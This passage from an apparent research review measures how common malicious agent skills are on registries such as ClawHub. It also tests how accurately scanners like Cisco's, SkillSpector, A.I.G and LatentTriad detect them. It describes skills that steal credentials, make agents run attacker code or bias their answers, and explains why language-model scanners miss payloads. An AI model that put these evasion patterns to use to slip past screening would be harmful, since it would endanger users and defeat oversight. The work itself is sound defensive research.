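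Removing malicious skills can change their measured rate within days. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues confirmed 76 malicious skills, but only eight were still available when they published their report on 5 February. Their study therefore supports a rate of 1.9% among all skills ClawHub had ever hosted and roughly 0.2% among those people could still install.

Something similar may have happened in June. ClawHub's judge had rated 206 skills malicious on 31 May, but three weeks later Xiong and Zhang found only one listing that the registry's language-model scanner labelled malicious. ClawHub may have taken down the rest, or the two studies may have recorded different verdicts. Between 22 June and 14 July, 1,601 listings disappeared from the registry, but the crawls don't record why. If an eighth of them were malicious, that would be about 200 skills, nearly as many as the judge had rated malicious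 on 31 May.

A snapshot can also miss skills that become malicious after it is taken. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes a campaign that Zenity Labs found on skills.sh in summer 2026. Attackers copied popular skills, kept the copies harmless while they gained installations, and only later added instructions to steal passwords and keys. A review before that change would have correctly labeled the copies benign.

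### Which figures are lower bounds

The four counts of confirmed malicious skills (76, 131, 157 and 400) are lower bounds because reviewers read only skills that a scanner or sandbox had picked out. Snyk's count of 76 is an especially loose bound because its researchers did not have time to review every flag. Koi found 341 malicious skills on the same registry in the same week. If most of those were also in Snyk's collection, Snyk confirmed less than a quarter of the malicious skills there.

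Snyk's team reports that its critical-level detectors caught 90% to 100% of the confirmed malicious skills. Reviewers had found those skills by checking what the detectors flagged, so the figure doesn't show how many malicious skills the detectors missed.

Koi's count of 341 is also a lower bound, but it is probably closer to the true number, because Koi audited the whole registry during a campaign whose skills were easy to recognise. All these bounds depend on the reviewers' labels being right.

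The two counts of 206 automated verdicts could be too high or too low. Koc and colleagues decline to estimate prevalence from theirs. The October figure of 3.3%, from Pandey and colleagues, is the newest in the table and about ten times that of Koc and colleagues. Pandey and colleagues had a language model read every file, which may have revealed attacks that other methods miss. But their malicious verdicts may include openly described security tools, and nobody has finished checking them. In other large scans, reviewers confirmed 21% of the flagged skills they read for Liu and colleagues, 36% for Etteib and colleagues and 65% for Wang and colleagues. If the share of correct verdicts in the October scan fell in the same range, the rate would be between 0.7% and 2.1%.

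### Share of skills and share of installations

If 0.3% of skills are malicious, the chance that a given installation is malicious could still be much lower or higher, because downloads are unevenly spread across skills. In the June crawl by Xiong and Zhang, the top 1% of ClawHub skills had 21.4% of all downloads, and the bottom half had 18.8%. That is an average of about 20,400 downloads per skill in the top 1% and 360 in the bottom half.

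Suppose 200 of the 65,175 skills were malicious. They would account for about 0.1% of downloads if they were typical of the bottom half, and 6.6% if they were typical of the top 1%.

Some malicious skills have been widely installed. Tencent puts ClawHavoc at 1,184 skills and 247,693 installations, and reports that five of the seven most downloaded skills were malicious at its peak. On skills.sh, according to TechRadar, a single family of malicious skills, which would barely change a count of skills, had more than 1.7 million installations, nearly seven times as many as ClawHavoc.

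Installation figures are poor evidence of how many people use a skill, however. The 1.7 million installations do not represent separate users, since one person can install a skill repeatedly. In March, researchers at the security company Silverfort found that anyone could raise a ClawHub skill's download count without logging in, and they used the flaw to push a test skill to the top of the rankings. A high count may therefore reflect an attacker's efforts to inflate it, though a high ranking also attracts real users and agents that choose their own skills.

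### A range for planning

A large registry that already removes known malware can defensibly plan for 0.1% to 1% of its listed skills to be malicious. The lower end matches the 131 skills that Etteib and colleagues confirmed and the 95 that Yang and colleagues kept from the January collection. The upper end is ClawHub's March rate of 0.61%, adjusted for the possibility that the scan caught only about 60% of the malicious skills. The October study is a reason to check that a plan would still work at 3%. A new registry with little screening should prepare for a campaign that briefly raises the rate above 10%.

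Yang and colleagues crawled 85,130 ClawHub skills, of which between 85 and 850 would be malicious at rates of 0.1% to 1%. If a screening method had 90% recall and a 10% false positive rate, reviewers would open about 112 flagged skills for each malicious one at the lower rate and about 12 at the higher rate.

To narrow the range, a registry would need to have people review a random sample of its skills, including those no scanner had flagged. None of the studies in the first table did this. Xiong and Zhang had two people label 180 ClawHub skills without seeing the scanners' results, but the skills came from a pool of 276 whose archived files still matched the current version. The reviewers also flagged any skill that deserved a closer look, so their labels don't show how many were malicious.

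The next table shows how precise a random sample would be if 0.3% of the skills in it proved malicious.

| Skills reviewed | Malicious skills found | 95% confidence interval for the registry |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.06% to 0.88% |
| 5,000 | 15 | 0.17% to 0.49% |
| 10,000 | 30 | 0.20% to 0.43% |

A sample of 1,000 skills would hardly narrow the present range. A sample of 5,000 would narrow it until the upper end was about three times the lower, and would take one person around three months to review at the pace of Li and colleagues. Using a second reviewer and running the skills whose purpose is unclear from their files would both add to the work.

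The registry should sample from all the skills that publishers submit, including those it later blocks or removes, and record which are copies of one another. It could then report separate rates for submissions, current listings and campaigns. It could also estimate the share of installations that are malicious by removing fake downloads from its counts and then drawing a second sample in which each skill's chance of selection is proportional to its downloads.

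## Whether measured accuracy carries over to unfamiliar skills

A registry can predict how many of a scanner's flags will be correct only if it has a good estimate of prevalence and the recall and false-positive rate from published tests also hold for its own skills. Most test skills come from the same few public collections, so a scanner can score well by learning features peculiar to those collections. Wang, Liu and colleagues released *MaliciousSkillBench* in August 2026 partly to measure this effect.

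### How *MaliciousSkillBench* separates test skills from training skills

The benchmark draws on 13 public sources, 11 of which supplied malicious skills. Wang, Liu and colleagues started with 8,414 malicious records. Removing exact copies left 7,562, and merging those that differed only in formatting, such as trailing spaces, left 7,539. They then removed 34 skills with conflicting labels, which left 7,505 malicious skills in the final benchmark. It also has 2,235 benign skills, which come from only five of the sources.

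Many of the malicious skills still share a template, so the researchers also sorted them into structural families. They replaced details such as names, web addresses and file paths with placeholders, then scored the similarity of pairs of skills:

similarity = 0.36 × shared three-word sequences + 0.28 × similarity of word frequencies + 0.14 × shared structural lines + 0.12 × shared behaviour words + 0.10 × overlap in vocabulary

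Skills that scored at least 0.68 went into the same family. This produced 4,588 families, of which 3,219 contain a single skill and the largest contains 146.

The researchers then divided the skills into training and test sets in three ways:

- The random split puts 70% of the skills in training, 10% in validation and 20% in the test, whatever their family or source.
- The structure-disjoint split uses the same proportions but keeps each malicious family together, so no test skill shares a template family with a training skill.
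- The source-disjoint split tests on three whole sources (SkillHarm, ATR Skill Security and SkillFortifyBench) and trains only on the others.

### Recall held up on new sources, but false alarms rose sixfold

The best classifier that Wang, Liu and colleagues trained counts the words and two-word phrases in SKILL.md, giving more weight to those that are rare across the collection. During training it learns whether each one indicates a malicious or benign skill, and it adds up this evidence to classify each new skill.

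They scored it by macro-F1, which gives the two classes equal importance:

macro-F1 = (F1 for malicious skills + F1 for benign skills) / 2

| Split | Macro-F1 | Recall | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.932 | 96.5% | 9.4% |
| Structure-disjoint | 0.916 | 94.6% | 8.7% |
| Source-disjoint | 0.665 | 95.6% | 62.4% |

Shared templates explain little of the drop, since keeping families apart barely changed the results. On new sources, the classifier missed only 37 of 839 malicious skills but flagged 340 of 545 benign ones. If 1% of skills were malicious, its precision would be 9.4% at the random split's error rates and 1.5% at the source-disjoint split's.

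A higher threshold would remove some of the false alarms but could not restore the original accuracy. The chance that a random malicious skill scored higher than a random benign one fell from 98.6% on the random split to 80.9% on the new sources.

### How a classifier learns a source's style

The lack of variety in the benign training skills may explain this failure. With three sources held out, 1,643 of the 1,690 benign skills left for training and validation came from one source, SkillTrustBench, while the malicious ones came from eight. A classifier can do well on such data by learning the typical wording of SkillTrustBench's benign skills and treating everything else as malicious. It would catch most attacks from a new source but also flag many of that source's harmless skills.

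The classifier mislabeled a harmless skill for the website builder Wix as malicious when its training data included no other skills from the same source. The same text scored −0.36 with those skills in the training data and +0.51 without them, where a score above zero means malicious.

Wang, Liu and colleagues tested several simpler explanations:

- Layout alone is not enough. A classifier that saw only a document's length and its numbers of lines, headings, code blocks and links had a macro-F1 of 0.486 on the random split.
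- Automated tools had left traces in 1,771 skills, such as lines marking where the original SKILL.md began and ended. Removing these traces left the FPR on new sources at 62.4%.
- Using equal numbers of malicious and benign skills cut that FPR to 43.3%. The surplus of malicious skills therefore explains part of the problem, but not all of it.

The choice of held-out sources doesn't seem to explain the high false positive rate (FPR) either. When the researchers held out one source at a time, the FPR ranged from 50.0% on SkillFortifyBench to 93.3% on AgentTrap. SkillScreen, a much larger model, did better but still flagged 36.0% of benign skills from unseen sources at its ordinary threshold.

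The 62.4% is not an estimate of what would happen on ClawHub, however. The three held-out sources contain very different mixes of skills:

| Held-out source | Malicious skills | Benign skills | Recall | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillHarm | 728 | 0 | 95.2% | – |
| ATR Skill Security | 21 | 455 | 90.5% | 64.4% |
| SkillFortifyBench | 90 | 90 | 100% | 52.2% |

The overall recall therefore comes mostly from SkillHarm, and the overall FPR mostly from ATR Skill Security. The recall may also be too high, because about 42% of SkillHarm's distinct skills belong to families that also include skills from SkillSafetyBench, which was not held out. A new source differs from the old ones in how people collected, wrote and labelled its skills, and the test can't separate the effects of these differences. A classifier trained on benign skills from many registries might do much better.

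### LatentTriad and source-matched pairs

A classifier can't use a skill's source as a clue to its label if each source contributes equal numbers of malicious and benign skills. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LatentTriad*, paired each of 2,915 malicious skills with a benign one from the same source. They preferred one from the same original family, and otherwise matched by size and number of files.

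LatentTriad, a detector that appeared in November 2026, examines a language model's internal activations while the model reads a task and a skill, before it writes or runs anything. It extracts three summaries at eight depths in the network. The first averages the activations for the skill's stated purpose, the second averages those for its instructions, scripts and other files, and the third is the model's state after it has read the whole input.

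Three classifiers turn these summaries into probabilities that the skill is malicious. The first, *b*, uses the final state. The second, *o*, uses the instructions and files. The third, *g*, measures how far the relations among the three summaries depart from those in benign skills. The combined score is

score = max(*b*, min(*o*, *g*))

LatentTriad flags a skill if the score is at least 0.5. A high *b* is enough by itself to flag the skill, but a high *o* counts only if *g* is high too. If *b* = 0.3, *o* = 0.8 and *g* = 0.6, the score is 0.6 and LatentTriad flags the skill. If *g* were 0.2, the score would be 0.3 and the skill would pass.

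Yu and colleagues tried the method with seven language models and kept related skills out of training when testing. F1 across all the skills was 99.0% to 99.2%, with an FPR of 1.1% to 1.4%. But MalSkillBench supplied 89.9% of the skills. When each source counted equally, F1 was 93.0% to 94.6% and the FPR was 8.0% to 11.2%. The results for one model, Llama-3.1-8B, show why:

| Source | Benign skills | Flagged | FPR |
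|---|---|---|---|
| MalSkillBench | 2,621 | 17 | 0.6% |
| SkillFortify | 180 | 0 | 0% |
| SkillsBench-1650 | 63 | 10 | 15.9% |
| Agent-skill malware | 29 | 1 | 3.4% |
| ATR Skill Benchmark | 22 | 5 | 22.7% |
| All | 2,915 | 33 | 1.1% |

The three smallest sources have too few benign skills to estimate a precise false-positive rate for each. Across all three, however, LatentTriad flagged 16 of 114 benign skills (14%), compared with 17 of 2,801 (0.6%) across the two largest sources.

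In all these tests, the training data still included every source. When Yu and colleagues held out one source at a time, average F1 fell to 73.2% and average recall to 76.6%. Half of the test skills were malicious, so a scanner that flagged everything would score an F1 of 66.7%. If every source had these average values, the false positive rate would be about a third. Part of the drop may come from having less training data, because holding out MalSkillBench left only 294 of the 2,915 pairs for training.

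Matching by source is still clearly better than mixing sources freely, but it can't remove differences between malicious and benign skills within a source. In MalSkillBench, for example, language models wrote most of the malicious skills, while the benign ones are popular skills from ClawHub. In *MaliciousSkillBench*, 904 of the malicious skills from MalSkillBench contained traces of automated construction, which could reveal which skill in a pair is malicious. In a separate test on 256 pairs from the same five sources, with a variant of the detector and different selection rules, LatentTriad flagged 32% to 41% of the benign skills when each source was weighted equally.

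### One scanner, with false-positive rates from 0.8% to 67%

Ready-made scanners don't train on a benchmark's skills, but their measured error rates can vary even more. Cisco's open-source scanner is a good example because many teams have tested it. It can apply fixed rules alone, or add either an analysis of how data moves through the code or a language model.

| Test | How the team ran the scanner | FPR | Recall |
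|---|---|---|---|
| *MaliciousSkillBench* | data-flow analysis, high or critical findings, SKILL.md only | 0.8% | 6.4% |
| Yang, Fu and colleagues | rules only, high or critical findings | 1.3% | 6.7% |
| *MaliciousSkillBench* | data-flow analysis, medium findings or above, SKILL.md only | 2.5% | 12.7% |
| Yu and colleagues | default mode, high or critical findings | 3.1% | 26.7% |
| Li, Ying and colleagues, on MalSkillBench | default mode | 13.1% | 44.7% |
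| Yang, Fu and colleagues | rules only, medium findings or above | 17.4% | 47.3% |
| Li, Ying and colleagues, on SkillTrustBench | default mode | 30.5% | 79.1% |
| Li, Ying and colleagues, on SkillTrustBench | with a language model | 53.7% | 97.0% |
| Truong-Le and colleagues | default mode, any finding | 55% | 91% |
| Truong-Le and colleagues | with a language model, scanner's own verdict | 67% | 85% |

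In the first eight rows, recall rises each time the FPR does, as one would expect if the teams had mostly run the scanner at different operating points. At the setting that gave the 0.8% FPR, the scanner missed almost 94% of the malicious skills, so that figure does not show that it is accurate.

Some rows differ in only one respect, which helps to separate the causes. The two results from Yang, Fu and colleagues show that the threshold matters a great deal. Adding the language model raised the false positive rate on SkillTrustBench from 30.5% to 53.7%. The choice of benign skills also matters, since the default mode flagged more than twice as many on SkillTrustBench as on MalSkillBench.

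The benign skills can't explain the lowest figure, however. About three-quarters of the benign skills in *MaliciousSkillBench* come from SkillTrustBench, where Li, Ying and colleagues measured an FPR of 37.1% with data-flow analysis. In *MaliciousSkillBench*, the scanner raised only 17 false alarms. Even if all 17 were on skills from SkillTrustBench, the FPR on those skills would be only 1.0%. The gap must come mainly from the threshold, the scanner's version or the files it received. Wang, Liu and colleagues gave it only SKILL.md, so it could not flag anything in a bundled script. They also ran it with an older version of a pattern-matching library than it requires.

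The highest figures are imprecise because Truong-Le and colleagues used only 60 benign skills. Their 55% has a 95% confidence interval of about 42% to 67%. But results can agree well when two teams use the same skills and a similar setting. Cisco's scanner, run with a language model, flagged 36.6% of MalSkillBench's benign skills when the benchmark's developers tested it and 38.8% when Li, Ying and colleagues did. A published FPR is therefore useful to a registry only if it plans to run the scanner the same way on similar skills.

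### Tests on a developer's own benchmark

The scanner SkillFortify checks whether a skill can access more than it declares. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, tested it on a purpose-built benchmark of 270 malicious and 270 benign skills. The scanner raised no false alarms and had an F1 of 96.15%, which means it caught 250 of the malicious skills. If the 270 benign skills had been typical of other benign skills, the true false positive rate would almost certainly have been below about 1.1%.

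On *MaliciousSkillBench*, SkillFortify flagged 45.1% of the benign skills and caught only 56.6% of the malicious ones. The source-disjoint test set includes 180 skills from Bhardwaj's own benchmark, so it allows a direct comparison with the same version and threshold:

| Test skills | Malicious skills caught | Benign skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| From SkillFortify's own benchmark | 87 of 90 (97%) | 0 of 90 |
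| From the other two sources | 125 of 749 (17%) | 272 of 455 (60%) |

SkillFortify did well only on its own benchmark, which *MaliciousSkillBench* classes as synthetic. Bhardwaj proves mathematically that a skill the analysis reports as safe can't exceed its declared access in the situations the proof covers, but this doesn't guarantee a low rate of false alarms. Bhardwaj also found that tracing information through the skills caught nothing that pattern matching had missed, so the high score depended on patterns that happened to suit the benchmark's 540 skills.

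SkillTrustBench is harder to dismiss because it draws on real registries. In *Securing the AI Agent*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe how they selected its 5,520 cases from 62,652 skills. They work at Tencent, which makes the A.I.G scanner, and the leaderboard they report compares nine versions of A.I.G, each using a different language model. Only the top two have an F1 above 0.98. The table shows four of the nine, with the precision each would have at 1% prevalence.

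| Language model in A.I.G | F1 | Recall | FPR | Precision at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.985 | 99.7% | 6.6% | 13% |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.984 | 99.7% | 7.2% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.979 | 96.4% | 1.2% | 45% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.957 | 99.0% | 18.7% | 5% |

The F1 ranking is a poor guide to choosing a model for screening a registry. Claude Opus 4.6 ranks first and Gemini 3.5 Flash third, but on a registry Gemini's precision would be more than three times Opus's. The published rates are consistent with a test set of about 390 positive cases and 166 benign ones, probably with suspicious skills counted as positive. With so few benign cases, false alarms have little effect on F1. Gemini's 1.2% false positive rate would represent only two false alarms, so its true rate could be above 4%.

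Tencent improves the scanner by collecting its mistakes and revising its prompts and rules. If those mistakes include benchmark cases, the benchmark scores will be higher than scores on new skills. There is some evidence that A.I.G flags many more skills in practice. On ClawHub, it reported at least one high-severity finding for 28.0% of skills, although a finding is weaker than a verdict and ClawHub may use a different language model.

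### What a convincing test would need

A developer would first have to fix the scanner's version, mode and threshold. Testers would then collect skills published after that, from registries the developer had not used, and give the scanner the complete folders. They should report recall and FPR at several thresholds, because scanners tuned differently are hard to compare using a single pair of figures.

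The FPR is fairly easy to measure on a real registry because nearly all the skills are benign. If at most 1% of skills are malicious, the FPR is within about one percentage point of the share the scanner flags in a random sample. SkillSpector advised against installing 45.8% of ClawHub's skills, so its FPR there must be at least 45% if that advice counts as a flag. On *MaliciousSkillBench*, where it read only SKILL.md and used no language model, its FPR by the same measure was 0.2%.

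Reviewers could get a more exact figure by reading the flagged skills in the sample and removing the malicious ones from the count. With a random sample of about 1,500 skills, they could measure an FPR of 1% to within half a percentage point. The scanner would flag only about 15 benign skills at that rate, so even a small team could repeat the test after every update.

Recall is much harder to measure because testers need attacks that the developer has not seen, and copies from one campaign should count only once. Even if a scanner misses none, testers need 29 independent attacks to show with 95% confidence that its recall is at least 90%. One registry might take a long time to supply that many, so several could pool newly reported attacks and any that reviewers find in random samples of skills the scanners passed. Each registry should also contribute benign skills so that testers can report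 both error rates by registry.

The testers would also need to repeat the measurement with new attacks, because recall on known samples overstates recall against attackers who adapt to scanners.

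## Why scanners flag benign skills and pass malicious ones

Error rates don't show why a scanner makes mistakes, which a developer needs to know to fix it. In November 2026, Yang and colleagues ran six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 benign skills from seven datasets, after relabelling the skills that had been collected in the wild. They then read the scanners' reports and logs to find the causes of the errors.

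Four of the scanners screen skills for registries: ClawHub's own static rules, SkillSpector, A.I.G and Cisco's skill-scanner. The other two, skill-vetter and the rules-only skillscan-security, are community tools that had done well on earlier benchmarks. Cisco's scanner and SkillSpector work with or without a language model, so the six scanners have eight modes. Four of the modes need a model, and the researchers ran each of these with Qwen3.6, DeepSeek-V4 and GPT-5.4.

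### Results for the six scanners

| Scanner | Language model | Recall | FPR | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's static rules | none | 7.4% | 0% | 0.139 |
| skillscan-security | none | 85.1% | 50.4% | 0.771 |
| Cisco's scanner | none | 36.1% | 12.0% | 0.501 |
| Cisco's scanner | Qwen3.6 | 95.1% | 17.8% | 0.919 |
| Cisco's scanner | DeepSeek-V4 | 94.1% | 17.6% | 0.914 |
| Cisco's scanner | GPT-5.4 | 88.1% | 16.6% | 0.885 |
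| SkillSpector | none | 52.0% | 17.3% | 0.636 |
| SkillSpector | Qwen3.6 | 68.7% | 7.0% | 0.793 |
| SkillSpector | DeepSeek-V4 | 85.8% | 10.3% | 0.890 |
| SkillSpector | GPT-5.4 | 94.2% | 22.2% | 0.902 |
| skill-vetter | Qwen3.6 | 93.0% | 6.3% | 0.943 |
| skill-vetter | DeepSeek-V4 | 92.4% | 7.1% | 0.938 |
| skill-vetter | GPT-5.4 | 94.6% | 30.8% | 0.879 |
| A.I.G | Qwen3.6 | 87.5% | 13.6% | 0.891 |
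| A.I.G | DeepSeek-V4 | 79.8% | 7.3% | 0.864 |
| A.I.G | GPT-5.4 | 86.1% | 8.5% | 0.898 |

skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 had the best F1. ClawHub's rules flagged none of the 591 benign skills, which puts their true false-positive rate on similar skills below about 0.5%. skillscan-security caught far more attacks but flagged half of the benign skills. Its recall of 85.1% also leaves out 53 skills on which it failed to finish, all of them malicious. If a registry listed a skill whenever the scan failed, recall would be 80.0%.

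These rates depend on the settings that Yang and colleagues chose. With each of the three models, Cisco's scanner caught at least 146 of the 150 malicious skills they took from a benchmark called SkillBench-1650. Yang, Fu and colleagues, who developed SkillGate, also ran Cisco's scanner with a language model on what appears to be the same benchmark, but it caught 27. Chance can't explain a gap that large, so the two teams must have set up the scanner very differently.

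### Adding a language model to a set of rules

Cisco's scanner sends the skill's contents to a model in a single prompt and adds the model's findings to those from its rules. If both report the same problem, the scanner keeps the higher severity, and it flags a skill if any finding is high or critical. The model therefore can't clear a skill that the rules have flagged. The rules alone flagged 71 benign skills, which stayed flagged whichever model the researchers used. With Qwen3.6, the scanner flagged 34 more benign skills, but recall rose from 36.1% to 95.1%.

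SkillSpector uses a language model both to look for problems and to review findings, including those from its rules. It keeps only the findings that the model confirms with a confidence of at least 0.6. This review can reduce false alarms, which fell from 102 to 41 with Qwen3.6 and to 61 with DeepSeek-V4. They rose to 131 with GPT-5.4, which added more false alarms than it discarded. The review can also discard correct findings. In 109 cases, mostly with Qwen3.6, SkillSpector's rules had blocked a malicious skill but the full scanner passed it.

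NVIDIA tells users that the language model improves SkillSpector's precision to about 87%. Yang and colleagues measured 86% to 94%, but on a collection in which 60% of the skills were malicious. With the error rates they measured for GPT-5.4, precision would be about 4% if only 1% of the skills were malicious.

### The choice of language model

Models that miss fewer attacks usually raise more false alarms. When Yang and colleagues switched skill-vetter from Qwen3.6 to GPT-5.4, misses fell from 62 to 48 and false alarms rose from 37 to 182. F1 fell only from 0.943 to 0.879, but if 1% of skills were malicious, precision would fall from 13% to 3%. Among the models Wang and colleagues tried in MalSkills, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the highest recall, 95%, but also flagged more benign skills.

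No model is the strictest with every scanner. SkillSpector and skill-vetter had their highest recall with GPT-5.4, but Cisco's scanner had its lowest. *From Instructions to Exploits* reports the opposite for Cisco's scanner, with GPT-5.4 having the highest recall of five models (98.3%) and DeepSeek-R1 the lowest (81.2%). The published precision figures imply that the scanner flagged between 39% and 59% of the benign skills, depending on the model. A registry therefore has to test each combination of scanner and model on its own skills.

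The differences are largest on real attacks. Among the 95 wild skills that Yang and colleagues kept as malicious from the January collection, A.I.G caught 69 with Qwen3.6, 45 with GPT-5.4 and 9 with DeepSeek-V4. Cisco's scanner caught 87, 37 and 88 with the same three models. Many of these skills come from one publisher's template, so part of the variation may come from a single judgement repeated dozens of times.

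Models with similar overall scores can differ widely in how many malicious skills they catch. *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* (2026) compares five models in a scanner that checks whether a skill does what it declares. F1 ranged only from 0.882 to 0.949, but the models caught between 24 and 38 of 44 real malicious skills. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best F1 but caught 28, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 38 with almost the same F1. The exact order is uncertain with so few skills, as the paper acknowledges.

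### What sets off false alarms

Yang and colleagues examined up to three findings behind each false alarm and sorted 2,790 findings by cause.

| Cause | Share of findings | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access to credentials or local data | 36% | clawcall, which makes phone calls for users, sends its API key to the service that issued the key |
| Code that looks exploitable | 19% | skillscan-security mistook a JavaScript function declaration for code that runs arbitrary text |
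| Mismatch with declared scope | 12% | Cisco's scanner reported undeclared shell access, although the skill had declared it in a narrower form |
| Instruction-like text | 10% | A skill told the agent to start the next phase of a task without asking permission |
| Installers or remote code | 9% | SkillSpector flagged the official installation command for SDKMAN, a developer tool, because someone could compromise the download site |
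| Incomplete inspection | 6% | Cisco's scanner rates it a high-severity problem if it could analyse too little of a skill |
| Conflict with the model's safety policies | 3% | SkillSpector flagged vibetrader, a trading tool, for lacking risk warnings |
| Dependencies | 3% | SkillSpector dropped version limits when it looked up packages, and reported flaws that didn't apply |
| Hidden content | under 1% | A skill contained invisible spaces that concealed nothing |

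In the largest group, 47% of the findings concerned ordinary exchanges with an outside service and 39% concerned local files, such as a skill's own settings. The scanners correctly detected the access but did not account for whose data it was or where it was going. The maintainers of *Scientific Agent Skills* had the same problem. Their scan also produced 449 findings against groups of skills, and one of these treated nearly every skill that reads data as part of a possible relay for stealing it.

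Attackers could rarely exploit the code that the scanner flagged as exploitable. In 54% of these findings, the code handled only local inputs, such as the user's own files. In 45%, the scanner had misread the code or text. The remaining 1% were possible vulnerabilities, which are not evidence of malice.

In 43% of the findings that a skill didn't match its declared scope, the skill did overstate what it could do or ask for more permissions than it needed, and in another 18% it had no explicit permission declaration. Pandey and colleagues found that inaccurate declarations are common on ordinary skills, so a scanner that blocks skills for them will block many whose authors were only careless.

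Scanners can even mistake protective instructions for attacks. Sanko and Tian tested newer versions of Cisco's scanner and SkillSpector on lines that affect how closely a person supervises an agent. SkillSpector's rule against excessive autonomy flagged both "do not auto-approve" and instructions to approve automatically. In three of the four modes they tested, between 23% and 29% of the flagged lines increased human control. In the fourth, where Cisco's scanner used a language model, 13% did.

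The causes also differ by scanner. Access to credentials or local data accounts for 51% of the findings from skillscan-security, which has rules for combinations of secrets and network access. SkillSpector makes a separate model call to compare a skill's behaviour with its declared scope, and mismatches between the two account for 40% of its findings in that mode. Code that looks exploitable accounts for 52% of A.I.G's findings. The overall percentages would therefore have been different if the study had included other scanners.

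### Attacks that scanners notice but don't block

To explain the misses, Yang and colleagues compared each scanner's findings with the skill's malicious part (the payload). The table separates misses where no finding identified the payload from misses where a finding did but the scanner still passed the skill. It pools all three models and leaves out mislabeled skills and files the scanner had excluded.

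| Scanner | Misses | Payload not noticed | Payload noticed but not blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's static rules | 812 | 802 | 10 (1%) |
| skillscan-security | 119 | 92 | 27 (23%) |
| Cisco's scanner, rules only | 560 | 426 | 134 (24%) |
| SkillSpector, rules only | 421 | 282 | 139 (33%) |
| Cisco's scanner with a model | 185 | 66 | 119 (64.3%) |
| SkillSpector with a model | 446 | 134 | 312 (70.0%) |
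| A.I.G | 399 | 47 | 352 (88.2%) |
| skill-vetter | 167 | 16 | 151 (90.4%) |

Rule-based scanners miss attacks mostly because no rule matches them. A rule may exist for that kind of attack but not for the form the code takes, or the attack may be an instruction to the agent or user in ordinary language. Scanners with a language model can interpret such instructions, so they usually detect the payload, but then they rate its severity too low or dismiss it.

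Cisco's scanner and SkillSpector often grade a payload too low. On SkillSpector's points scale, for instance, a single high-severity finding, even a correct one, is not enough to trigger a recommendation against installing the skill.

skill-vetter and A.I.G more often explain the payload away. The commonest single reason that Yang and colleagues found across the two was that the folder contained no executable code for the harmful step, even though the instructions told someone to carry it out. In other cases, the model decided that the harm was too indirect, or outside the scanner's scope. Sometimes it advised the user to install the skill after removing the dangerous part. skill-vetter did this with project-init, the skill that makes every later session download and run an attacker's code.

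Some of these dismissals may be a side effect of trying to reduce false alarms. Yang, Zheng and colleagues, who describe A.I.G, consider over-reporting the main failing of a language model used as an auditor, so they devote much of each audit rule to conditions under which the model must not report a problem. A general principle of A.I.G's code audits is to ignore or downgrade flaws that an attacker can't trigger remotely. This makes sense for ranking accidental vulnerabilities, but a malicious skill is already on the user's computer when it acts. In 120 of A.I.G's misses, the scanner detected the payload but dismissed it as outside its scope.

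Attacks that distort what the agent tells the user are especially easy to dismiss. skill-vetter classified one instruction to favour a particular vendor as a quality problem, not an attack. In *MalSkillBench*, A.I.G caught only 35.8% of the skills that insert biased or false content into an agent's answers, and Cisco's scanner with a model caught 32.1%. Both caught more than 96% of attacks placed in code.

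### Why higher severity ratings would not fix this

When a scanner detects attacks but rates them too low, raising the ratings is harder than it sounds. For example, skillscan-security has a rule that reports network access a skill has not declared. In one test skill, the rule correctly flagged an upload of customer data but rated it medium, so the skill passed.

That rule matched 48.3% of the malicious skills and 29.3% of the benign ones. If a registry where 1% of skills are malicious blocked every match, fewer than two blocks in a hundred would be correct. Yang and colleagues identified the types of finding that most often led to low grades in other scanners, and those types were also common on benign skills. Adding rules to close gaps in coverage also risks flagging benign skills.

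Scanning is difficult, according to *MalSkillBench*, because the same action can be a normal step in one skill and an attack in another. A severity rating based on the action alone can't distinguish them. The scanner has to judge whether the skill's advertised task justifies the action before it assigns a severity.

### Revising the instructions

Yang and colleagues tried to improve this judgement in skill-vetter by adding two sets of instructions to its prompt. The first tells the model not to dismiss an attack it has already identified for reasons such as the skill containing no code or the harm coming later. The second lists things that don't prove malice by themselves, such as ordinary authentication, broad permissions and missing files, and requires evidence of harmful behaviour in the skill.

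They tested the original and revised prompts three times with each model. Two of the test sets each had 150 malicious and 150 benign skills from MalSkillBench and SkillTrustBench that the earlier analysis had not used. The third, SkillSafetyBench, was new to the study and had 154 malicious and 112 benign skills. The table gives averages before and after the revision.

| Test set | Model | Missed attacks | False alarms | F1 |
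|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalSkillBench | Qwen3.6 | 22.7 → 19.7 | 12.7 → 7.7 | 0.878 → 0.905 |
| MalSkillBench | GPT-5.4 | 10.7 → 6.3 | 66.3 → 8.7 | 0.784 → 0.950 |
| MalSkillBench | DeepSeek-V4 | 20.3 → 14.3 | 19.3 → 5.0 | 0.867 → 0.933 |
| SkillTrustBench | Qwen3.6 | 8.7 → 7.3 | 5.7 → 2.7 | 0.952 → 0.966 |
| SkillTrustBench | GPT-5.4 | 1.3 → 2.0 | 53.0 → 15.0 | 0.846 → 0.946 |
| SkillTrustBench | DeepSeek-V4 | 5.7 → 6.3 | 5.7 → 2.3 | 0.962 → 0.971 |
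| SkillSafetyBench | Qwen3.6 | 109.3 → 114.3 | 1.7 → 0.7 | 0.445 → 0.402 |
| SkillSafetyBench | GPT-5.4 | 52.3 → 32.3 | 7.7 → 1.7 | 0.772 → 0.877 |
| SkillSafetyBench | DeepSeek-V4 | 103.0 → 65.3 | 0.3 → 0.3 | 0.496 → 0.723 |

A few paragraphs of instructions improved F1 in eight of the nine settings. The clearest gain was in GPT-5.4's false positive rate, which had made it look like a poor choice for skill-vetter. On the first two test sets together, that rate fell from about 40% to 8%, while recall barely changed on one set and improved on the other.

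The exception is Qwen3.6 on SkillSafetyBench, where skill-vetter missed five more attacks on average with the revised prompt. Its miss rate rose from 71% to 74%, and the high starting rate is more worrying than the increase. In the main comparison, skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 was the best scanner, with 93.0% recall. The best result on SkillSafetyBench, with GPT-5.4, was still a 21% miss rate.

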